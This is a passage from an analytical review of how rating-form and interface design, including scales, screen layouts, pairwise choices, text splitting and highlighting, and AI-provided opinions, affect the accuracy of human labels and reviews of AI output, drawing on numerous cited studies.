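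Mertsiotaki and colleagues report that the group using the new form took about 16 minutes longer, but their total for the old form is a misprint ("20:64"). The average times for the eight pages add up to about 22 minutes with the old form and 36 with the new one, a difference of nearly 14 minutes. The researchers suggest that the new form may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking, but they also report that most of the extra time went into writing comments, which leaves less of it for thinking about the ratings. An employer who pays raters by the hour would want evidence of better ratings before accepting a form that takes more than 50% longer.

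The evidence on agreement is the weakest. The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when ratings vary mainly because the texts differ and not because the raters do. The coefficient rose only slightly, from 0.965 to 0.975. It was already near its maximum, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen both good and bad answers from each model. The study gives the same 95% confidence interval for both figures, −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither. A confidence interval should contain its own estimate, so these intervals must be wrong and can't show whether the rise was more than chance.

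Mertsiotaki and colleagues call for larger studies to test whether better forms improve ratings, which groups of five are too small to show.

### Faults that emerge when researchers repeat a study

Much of what researchers know about faulty rating forms comes from attempts to repeat old evaluations. Calò and colleagues found their four forms in ReproHum, a project in which laboratories rerun published human evaluations of language software. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024), the usual reference on the subject, warns that a confusing form makes it hard for raters to enter correct ratings. It also covers wrongly excluded raters or data, reporting mistakes and ethical failings. A follow-up, *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024), argues that researchers could avoid such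 mistakes by automating as much of the process as is practical.

Some of these repeat studies had problems with their own tools. In *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization*, Ito, Fang and colleagues (2023) had three doctoral students score summaries sentence by sentence in a spreadsheet. In several places the number of scores didn't match the number of sentences, and the students had to correct their work. The researchers think the spreadsheet probably caused the errors, but they don't report how many there were. Comparing the totals wouldn't have caught two scores entered in each other's rows, because the number of scores would still have been correct.

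In *ReproHum #0729-04*, Mille and Lorandi (2025) found that the rating program they received from the original researchers didn't save the ratings. It also lacked two features that the original paper described, a highlighting tool and a "Skip" button for raters who couldn't decide which of two summaries was better. Mille and Lorandi added saving and rebuilt the highlighting tool, but left out the button because they couldn't tell whether the original raters had had it.

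Mille and Lorandi's four raters split two against two on 25 of the 63 pairs, when random choices would produce about 24 such splits. The researchers suspect that the summaries were very similar, which a better form wouldn't change. A missing "Skip" button could also contribute to a result like this, because undecided raters have to pick something.

The form's effect is just as hard to isolate in *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rebuilt a form on which raters used a slider to score how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. The average score fell from 84 out of 100 in the original study to 63. They had also replaced professional raters with crowdworkers and had to omit the practice session in which the original raters could ask questions, so the new form may have had nothing to do with the drop. However, its software corrupted the ratings for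 nine items when saving them.

### Do worse forms give less repeatable results?

ReproHum's laboratories have repeated parts of the evaluations behind all four forms the experts inspected. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report how much the average scores varied between runs, as a percentage of the scores themselves, corrected for the small number of runs. They consider variation up to about 10% good and above about 30% poor.

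| Form | Experts' mean score (0 to 2) | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralREG | 1.19 | 3 (clarity) |
| Figurative language | 0.95 | 16 (similes), 18 (idioms) |
| Baseball comparison | 0.43 | 20 to 22 (three criteria) |
| Baseball fact-counting | 0.29 | 12 (supported facts), 85 (contradicted facts) |

Four forms are too few, and their tasks too different, to show that worse forms produce less repeatable ratings. On the fact-counting form, raters gave fairly stable counts of supported facts but very unstable counts of contradicted ones, a difference that is hard to explain by the form's quality. Belz and colleagues didn't assess the forms' usability. They associate poor repeatability with small numbers of raters, long scales, demanding judgments and tasks that involve counting.

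A form with known faults can also give the same result twice. *ReproHum #0124-03* (Mahamood, 2024) repeated the clarity part of the NeuralREG evaluation with 60 new raters and almost the same form. Average ratings for the six sets of texts ranged from 4.69 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 to 5.42 originally, and the original conclusions held. This is reassuring about random slips but much less so about errors that the form encourages, since a misleading default would push the ratings in the same direction in both runs.

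To find errors of that kind, researchers have to compare the faulty form with a repaired one. Calò and colleagues planned to redesign one of their four forms and run new evaluations with both versions. The fact-counting form would be a good choice because it had the lowest score and its correct answers can be checked. The researchers could work out the correct counts from the baseball statistics beforehand, then count the raters' wrong answers on each version.

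## How much do scales and screen layout change the labels?

A form with no obvious faults can still influence people's answers. Survey researchers have found for decades that people answer differently when the wording or order of the questions changes, and reviewers probably do too. Beck argues in *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025) that labelling closely resembles filling in a web survey, because a person looks at something and picks from a fixed set of answers.

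*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) notes that people respond differently when a survey asks whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when it asks whether the government should "allow" them. Opinions are more sensitive than facts to changes like this. People also "satisfice", which means they settle for a good enough answer without weighing all the others. If reviewers respond as people do in surveys, the screen should matter more when they judge whether an AI's reply is harmful than when they check a date in it.

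### One screen or two

Kern and colleagues had 917 crowdworkers in the United States label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet on each design, which gave about 9,000 judgments per design.

| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
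|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Both shares were lowest when the two labels appeared together. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the usual design because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels side by side may have made them focus on the difference and choose between them. The study can't separate these explanations, and the researchers say they should have included a version with the boxes in the opposite order.

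Some of the gaps in the table are much better supported than others. Each design had only about 180 raters, who labelled up to 50 tweets each. If one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.1 with each other (an assumed figure), 9,000 judgments would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The 7.2-point gap in offensive labels between the first two designs would then be about four times its standard error, which is far more than chance usually produces. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech labels between the second and third designs would be smaller than its standard error. Kern and colleagues report this gap as clearly significant (t = 5.93), but the published percentages give a t value of only about 2 even if every judgment is independent, so the gap deserves little weight.

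The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that Beck and three of the same team published in 2022. Raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive with both questions on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8% with the questions on separate screens. Splitting the questions therefore lowered the offensive share in 2022 but raised it in 2023. Order had a large effect on hate speech labels in the earlier experiment. Raters called 46.6% of tweets hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second. Differences in the tweets or the screens may explain why the results don't match.

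Kern and colleagues also tested whether screen design affects models trained on the labels. They trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each of the five designs, then tested how well each copy predicted labels pooled from all five designs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels scored 77.2% and the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the one-screen model in the middle.

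Those differences are small, and the models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others. The models' predictions differed more. On offensive language, agreement between the models trained on the four split designs was 0.86 to 0.90 (Krippendorff's alpha), but the one-screen model's agreement with them was only 0.68 to 0.75. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that the choice of screen had changed which tweets the model flags.

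### Earlier items affect later ones

Reviewers usually see items in sequence, and earlier items can affect how they label later ones. Beck describes a contrast effect in the 2022 data, in which raters labelled a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reports tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. A mediocre AI answer may likewise seem acceptable after three terrible ones.

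In a later study, Beck and colleagues found that people became slightly less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task progressed. In the 2023 table, raters who went through all their tweets twice likewise used each label less often when it came in the second round, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but haven't tested for it.

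Beck recommends showing items in random order so that the same tweet doesn't always follow the same neighbour. This spreads the errors across items, but each rater's judgments still depend on what came before. Random order isn't always practical. In active learning, a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most, and Beck warns that this could strengthen order effects. An alert queue that puts the most alarming cases first might have the same problem, since every later case follows a worse one.

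### Clicking or dragging

A tool can change what people select even when it permits the same answers. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, asked 332 people to label ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that supported their choice. Most could drag the mouse across a phrase or click single words, but some could only click. With the same instructions, the median participant who could drag highlighted 14.2% of the words, compared with 5.7% for those who could only click. People who could drag tended to select "worst movie I have seen", while the others tended to stop at "worst movie".

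The researchers had also tried six versions of the instructions, including one that asked for "ALL" the relevant words and one that asked for only the most important. The median share ranged from 8.7% to 13.4%, and the differences weren't significant. With 18 people analysed per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of wording, though the effect of dragging was large enough to detect.

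Dragging changed how much people highlighted but didn't make them agree more. Nearly everyone agreed on whether a review was positive, but agreement on the highlighted words was only about 0.3 with either control. It rose to 0.38 when the researchers removed dragging and also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", presumably because people then had to decide less often where a phrase ends.

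Some rating forms ask people to mark the faulty passages in an AI's answer. If a developer measures error by counting the marked words, adding a feature that lets people mark words by dragging could more than double the measured error, even if the answers stay the same.

### Ratings, pairs and best-worst sets

With a rating scale, raters score each reply separately, for example from 1 to 5, so they can record that two replies are both bad. But one person's 3 may be another's 4. *UI-Bench* (2025), a comparison of AI tools that build apps, gives this as its reason for using pairwise choice, in which raters only say which of two designs is better.

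To turn choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A reply whose strength is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of the time. The model then finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. *UI-Bench* cites earlier work on a version in which software selects the pairs as judging proceeds, with reported reliabilities of about 0.95 to 0.97. Values that high mean the ranking is very repeatable, though not necessarily right.

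Pairwise choice can reveal differences that a scale hides. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on an Nvidia dataset, compares raters' choices with helpfulness scores for the same replies. The correlation was 0.90, but when two replies had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The paper presents this as evidence that choices are more fine-grained than scores. Some of those preferences may reflect a shared taste for something other than helpfulness, such as tidier formatting.

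A pairwise choice also discards information that matters for oversight. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of chatbots in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the pairs in which human raters had judged both answers to contain made-up content. Anyone who sees only the winner won't know that it was faulty, so the form should at least offer "both are bad" as an answer.

Rating scales and direct choices can produce opposite rankings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher number when they valued each on a scale. Developers can't assume that ratings and choices measure the same preference.

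Best-worst scaling asks the rater to pick the best and the worst of a small set, usually four. These two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, because the best item beats the other three and the worst loses to the two in the middle as well. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual score for an item:

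score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

In best-worst scaling, reviewers pick the best and worst reply in each set. A reply's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of sets it appeared in. A reply picked as best in five of its eight sets and worst in one scores 0.5. Researchers can rank 1,000 replies using 2,000 sets of four, with each reply appearing in eight sets, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500 choices.

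*SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a project on similarity of meaning in African and Asian languages, chose best-worst scaling partly because Kiritchenko and Mohammad had found in 2017 that it gave more reliable scores than rating scales. Researchers in this field often measure reliability by splitting the judgments in half, scoring the items from each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Best-worst scaling looks better suited to short sentences than to chatbot replies, since a rater would have to keep four long answers in mind at once. Mertsiotaki and colleagues tried all these formats on AI answers, but with five people per form they couldn't show which was most reliable.

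### Left and right

On a pairwise form, raters might favour the reply on one side. *PARIKSHA* checked for this by repeating 10% of its pairs with the sides swapped, and over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favoured the second reply by 5.1%, but the paper couldn't tell whether this came from the position or from stronger models having written more of the second replies. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) removed that ambiguity by examining data with randomly assigned sides, and people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. AI models acting as judges tended to favour it, in one case choosing it over 60% of the time.

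Position bias in people therefore seems to be small on average. Some raters may still favour the left and others the right, which would cancel out in the average. Showing raters the same pair with the sides swapped can reveal this, but they may remember their first verdict and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test human position bias for this reason. The average also includes many pairs with an obvious winner, and position probably matters most when the replies are nearly equal.

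Randomising which side each model's reply appears on is easy and stops position bias from favouring one model over another. But if a rater picks the right-hand reply out of habit, that choice still enters the training data uncorrected.

### Preference labels for AI training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of preference forms "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how subtle changes affect users. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised experiments, which used a simple video game instead of chatbot replies.

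In the game, a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then watched pairs of short clips and said which was better. The researchers wanted to know whether people would judge the clips by the points scored during each one or by "regret", which measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible play. A vehicle that picks up coins while moving away from its destination can do well on points and badly on regret.

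A control group of 42 people saw only the clips. Another 39 also saw the points for each clip, and 43 saw the regret. Nobody told either group to use the number, but both groups' choices moved significantly towards it. For most training set sizes, a system that was trained on either group's choices and assumed people had judged by the number shown learned to play almost perfectly more often than one trained on the control group's choices.

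Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some combinations of standard and game. The researchers also taught people to apply a standard, with ten participants in each group. The training worked in the original game. When participants moved to a different game, only those who had learned to count points still applied what they had learned, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out.

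These results show that a number on the screen can change preferences even without instructions, but not how large the effect would be for chatbot replies, which have no official score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most chatbot training compares single responses, for which their standards are largely the same.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the rating forms used for commercial chatbots affect the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who also treat preference collection as a survey, read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and judged the disclosure insufficient. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that research on the feedback buttons inside chatbots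 is also scarce.

### When is a changed label a wrong one?

Kern and colleagues don't treat any of their five designs as correct. If every tweet has a true label, the differences between designs are errors. The highest and lowest shares of tweets labeled offensive were 59.0% and 51.6%, so at least one of those two designs would have to be off by 3.7 points or more, though the data don't show which. If tweets don't have true labels, the designs measure slightly different things, and the developer's choice of screen determines which of them the model learns.

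Without ground truth, researchers can't tell whether a screen that produces more hate-speech labels has changed the raters' sensitivity or only their response bias. In the video game, the researchers knew every rule and could calculate every score, but one clip could still be better than another on points and worse on regret, so whether a rater's choice was a mistake depended on which standard was used.

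Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater may also have had no real preference and answered because the form required it. They propose asking the same question again later, rewording it or changing the order, and giving less weight to answers that change. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency doesn't account for all of that figure. These checks also can't catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

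Errors are easier to identify when raters check facts. In an experiment Beck describes, people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a label if marking it as wrong also required them to supply the right value. Some of the missing corrections may have been false alarms, but the extra work gives people a reason to let real errors through. A form could avoid this by letting reviewers flag an error without fixing it.

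## Does splitting up or highlighting text help reviewers?

Reviewers often have to judge more text than they can comfortably keep in mind. Designers have tried splitting long answers into short pieces and colouring the parts that seem to matter most. In the studies so far, splitting has made people somewhat more accurate on factual material. Highlighting often saves time, but its effect on accuracy depends on what the colour means and how often it marks the right text.

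### How DxHF splits up two answers

DxHF, the rating form that Shi and colleagues designed, adds a "decompose" button to an ordinary pairwise form. When the rater clicks it, the two answers move to the sides of the screen and two lists of short claims appear between them. The software builds the lists in three steps:

1. It cuts each answer into sentences, and GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films", for example, yields one claim about writing them and another about directing them. GPT-4 has instructions to reuse the original words, though it occasionally changes some.
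2. A second language model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The lower the score, the paler the grey in which the claim appears.
3. The software compares the meanings of the claims in the two lists, draws a line between similar ones and labels the line with a keyword. When the rater points at a claim, its partner lights up too.

If one answer says that cooked rice keeps for four days and the other says a month, DxHF should join the two statements with a line. On an ordinary form they might be several paragraphs apart. The software doesn't check which is true. The fading could hide an error, because a false remark made in passing may get a low relevance score.

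Before recruiting anyone, Shi and colleagues simulated raters with a language model. The model scored the helpfulness of each answer, or of its separate claims. The researchers multiplied each score by a number, β, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the results into choices. A higher β makes the simulated rater pick the higher-scoring answer more consistently, and at β = 0 it picks at random. Simulated raters that used split, ranked and linked claims did best across the range of β. Because they did not have to navigate a screen, the simulation tests the information in the claims but not the display.

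### Did DxHF make raters more accurate?

Shi and colleagues then recruited 160 people online, who each compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with a plain form. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain form, where guessing would give 50%. The 4.7-point gain (p = 0.03) is one extra correct choice in about 21 comparisons. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, so one extra correct choice required about six more minutes of work.

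The gain was 6.4 points among the 138 participants who did not give their confidence the top rating. This fits the idea that splitting text helps most when a rater is unsure. However, participants rated their confidence after using each form, so the form may have affected who counted as unsure.

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the preference recorded in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. A participant who noticed an error that the original crowdworker had missed would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues observed that DxHF brought people's choices closer to the consensus, perhaps because people read more carefully, or because the fading steered them towards the same claims. The researchers accept that DxHF might introduce bias, and they kept the full answers on the screen partly for that reason.

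The extra time could also explain the result, since people might have done better on the plain form too if they had spent 18 more seconds on it. The study used only ten pairs of answers, and the researchers had excluded short answers, pairs of very different lengths and questions that required specialist knowledge. The result may therefore not hold for the harder comparisons that AI companies now need.

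In a follow-up study, 36 new people tried the full version of DxHF, a version without the links and a version without the fading. Each person made three comparisons with each version.

| Version | Correct choices | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% (72 of 108) | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% (71 of 108) | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 63.0% (68 of 108) | 3.81 |

People liked having both features, and the ratings differed significantly, but the gaps in accuracy amount to only one choice and four choices. The study is far too small to show whether either feature made people more accurate. It also had no version that only split the text, so it can't show how much the splitting contributed.

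Shi and colleagues recommend DxHF for factual and task-oriented comparisons, but not for judging tone, style or coherence. An answer whose claims are all true can still be condescending or rambling, and a list of its claims hides that. One participant warned that people might analyse the pieces without reading the full text. Others found plain text better for simple questions. Another said DxHF made comparison "easier and faster", although it slowed people down on average.

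### Maths solutions in four formats

Splitting up text has also helped people check an AI's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 university students to check worked solutions to school maths problems. Most solutions contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Each student judged ten solutions in one of four formats and identified the faulty step in any they rejected.

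The plain format showed the solution as ordinary text. The other three formats were interactive. A stepwise version showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. Another showed the solution as pseudo-code, which looks like a simple computer program, and the last showed it as a graph with arrows between the quantities. All three also included a summary of the problem and gave each variable its own colour.

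| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step located | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Each interactive format beat plain text significantly on accuracy, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another. None of the differences in time between pairs of formats was significant. (The paper prints the same overall test result, H = 13.12, for accuracy, error location and time, which can hardly be right for all three.)

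Zhou and colleagues call the percentages in the first column error detection rates, but they also include judgments of sound solutions. Every student saw nine faulty solutions and one sound one, so a student who rejected all ten without reading would score 90%, better than the average in any group. The paper's text gives no false-alarm rates, though a chart in the appendix has a bar for sound solutions. With about 31 students per format and one sound solution each, those rates would be very imprecise anyway.

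The scores still set limits on the catch rate. If H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

score = 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F)

The false-alarm rate F must lie between 0 and 1, so the plain-text group caught between 71% and 82% of the faulty solutions and the graph group caught between 84% and 95%. The graph group caught more whatever its false-alarm rate was. It might have done so by rejecting more solutions, but that wouldn't by itself show students which step was wrong, and the graph group was also much better at finding the wrong step. Part of that improvement may come from the graph's clearer boundaries between steps.

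The interactive formats added several features at once, so the study can't show which one helped. Students were most satisfied with the graph and found the pseudo-code most engaging. They would most like to study maths with the stepwise text, even though it was the least accurate of the three formats.

### Highlights that reassure

The colours in those formats drew on a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. A language model first repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then tags the same facts wherever it uses them in its answer. The reader sees each fact and its later uses in matching colours. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had 63 students each judge ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. The answers came from a set in which half were wrong, and one group saw them with the colours while the other saw them without.

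| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 62 s | 47 s |
| Catch rate | 72% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 21% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Students with highlights were faster and much more willing to approve answers, and they seem to have been slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that highlights lowered the catch rate is stronger than the evidence that they reduced false alarms. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students, the drop in the catch rate is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the drop in false alarms is less than one standard error.

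Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still raise the overall share of correct judgments, because language models are right more often than not. On their figures, this holds as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 10% were wrong, highlights would raise the share of correct judgments from 78% to 82%. But they would be a bad choice for somebody whose job is to catch errors, because students would miss 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%.

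The colours probably reassured people because they showed where the answer had used facts from the question. But an answer can use those facts and still be wrong, for example by multiplying where it should have divided.

### Highlights that warn

Colour can instead mark the parts most likely to be wrong. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI answers about a fictional company's internal documents. Many answers contained a planted statement that contradicted the documents or had no basis in them. Twelve people read 20 answers in each of four formats and took a short multiple-choice quiz on each answer. They could open the documents to check the answers.

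| Format | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Two colours plus written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly beat plain text, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants ranked formats with more information as more useful, though adding explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy. People also opened the documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for two colours alone. The evidence for that drop is weak, but if it is real, some people may have read the explanation instead of checking the source.

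GPT-5, which had also written the answers, highlighted all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. Few tools in ordinary use will be this accurate, especially on mistakes that weren't planted. The quiz measured whether people learned the right facts, not whether they could flag a faulty answer.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used warning colours on images in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*. An AI had drawn boxes around cars, cyclists and other objects in street scenes, and 120 people adjusted the boxes to fit more tightly. Half of the people saw each box with a border coloured on a scale from blue to red, where red meant the AI was unsure of the box's position. The AI estimated its uncertainty for each of the four edges, but the colour showed only the average, so people couldn't tell from it which edge to move.

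The researchers measured a box's quality as the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. The AI's boxes averaged 86.9%. People without colours raised this to 88.3% and people with colours to 89.0%, a medium-sized difference relative to the spread between people (d = 0.4, p = 0.015). The difference is only 0.7 points, but people with colours improved on the AI's boxes by about 50% more than the others did (2.1 points against 1.4). They also took 7.2% less time per image, though this result was borderline and wasn't significant in a stricter analysis. On easy images, the colours made no significant difference to quality or speed.

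People who worked without colours mostly adjusted boxes that were already good. With colours, people edited the blue boxes less and put more effort into the uncertain ones, which explains how they could be faster and more accurate at once. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that reviewers may take blue as a guarantee and stop checking those boxes. Their quality score covers only objects that the AI had boxed, so it wouldn't show whether people overlooked a car that the AI had missed.

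### Highlighted keywords

Some tools highlight words that are merely relevant to the decision. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024), Ara, Salemi and colleagues asked 13 volunteers from community emergency teams to decide whether tweets about Hurricane Ian concerned transport or damaged infrastructure. Each volunteer labelled 40 tweets with each of three aids.

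| Aid | Accuracy | Time for 40 tweets | "Enables accurate decisions" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted keywords | 57% | 16.6 min | 3.1 |
| AI-written reasons for and against | 54% | 25.2 min | 3.8 |
| Warnings about confusing words, plus missing context | 57% | 23.1 min | 4.5 |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. Volunteers rated the context aid highest for both accuracy and speed, although they worked significantly faster with highlighted keywords. The context aid even had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had built it partly from the correct labels for the same tweets.

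All three scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, but Ara and colleagues chose tweets that earlier beginners got wrong. Nobody labelled tweets without an aid, so the study can't show whether any of the aids helped.

### Faults outside the highlight

A highlight shows people where to look, so they may look less carefully elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. *The message matters* reviews experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly. When it left a cancer unmarked, or marked the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did without the software. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms.

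*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area first and the rest of the image less thoroughly. In one of its experiments, a wrong mark also affected how people interpreted what they found, making them more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump.

The evidence for text supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Kamei and colleagues gave their participants 20 more answers and reversed the highlighting labels on half of them. Quiz accuracy was 79% on the answers with reversed labels and 90% on the others. The two halves contained different questions, and everyone did this part last, so the reversed labels may not explain the whole gap.

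*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) tested highlights of mixed quality in a much larger experiment. More than 1,300 crowdworkers sorted research abstracts and product reviews, with useful highlights on none, a third, two thirds or all of the documents. Even when every highlight was useful, people were not significantly more accurate than those who had no highlights. On the product reviews, people whose highlights were useful only a third of the time did worse than every other group, including the one whose highlights were never useful. The latter group may have learned to ignore the highlights, while people who found some of them useful may have kept trusting them.

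Good highlights saved time. In a harder version of the task, in which 83% of the documents had useful highlights, the median decision took 13 seconds instead of 23, with the same median accuracy.

Whether a warning highlight helps overall depends on how many of the faults it marks. If m is the share of faults it marks, then:

overall catch rate = m × (catch rate for marked faults) + (1 − m) × (catch rate for unmarked faults)

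Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers catch 70% of faults without highlights. With highlights, they catch 90% of the marked faults but only 50% of the unmarked ones. The highlights then raise the overall catch rate only if they mark more than half of the faults. If they mark 80%, the overall rate rises to 82%, but reviewers have become worse at finding the faults the software misses, which are the ones that most need a human reviewer. An evaluator should therefore report the catch rates for marked and unmarked faults separately, and include some faults that the software is known to miss.

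Ramírez and colleagues suggest showing only the software's high-confidence highlights, or combining highlights from several sources. Showing fewer highlights would reduce misleading ones, but in a tool for finding errors it would also leave more faults unmarked. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues propose occasionally asking reviewers to check some low-uncertainty boxes, which would at least show whether reviewers had stopped looking at them.

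A designer could also let reviewers decide when to see the marks, much as raters choose when to press DxHF's "decompose" button. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks that appeared automatically with marks that people could request. With automatic marks, people missed 26% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. With marks on request, they missed 32% and had a false-alarm rate of 17%. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 1.17 for automatic marks and 1.42 for marks on request, so people were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when they could request marks. They missed more cancers only because they were more reluctant to report one.

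## Does seeing an AI's opinion make reviewers more accurate?

A highlight only shows reviewers where to look, but many tools also show another AI's opinion of the answer. Suppose a reviewer is checking the claim that cooked rice keeps for a month in the fridge. The tool could show a verdict ("inaccurate"), a confidence score, an explanation, a written critique of the whole answer, or only the web pages the AI found about storing rice. It could show these at the start or after the reviewer has given an opinion.

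Seeing a good AI's opinion often makes people more accurate than they are alone. But an employer could use the AI's verdicts without a reviewer, so a stricter test is whether the reviewer and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, which is much harder to achieve.

### What it takes to beat the AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave their own answer first, then questioned a chatbot freely and could change their minds. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

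Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot had got wrong. But they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right, judging by the published averages. In general, suppose an AI is right on a share q of the items. Reviewers who see its opinion are right on a share a of those items, and on a share b of the items where the AI is wrong. Then:

reviewers' accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

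Reviewers are more accurate than the AI only if they correct more of its verdicts than they spoil. That requires (1 − q) × b to be larger than q × (1 − a), where q is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of its right verdicts that reviewers keep, and b is the share of its wrong verdicts that they correct. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time and reviewers correct 64% of its errors, spoiling more than about 3% of its right verdicts makes them less accurate than the AI.

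In 20 of the 72 repairs, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer, so the correction wasn't really the participants' doing. In 40 others, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or did both.

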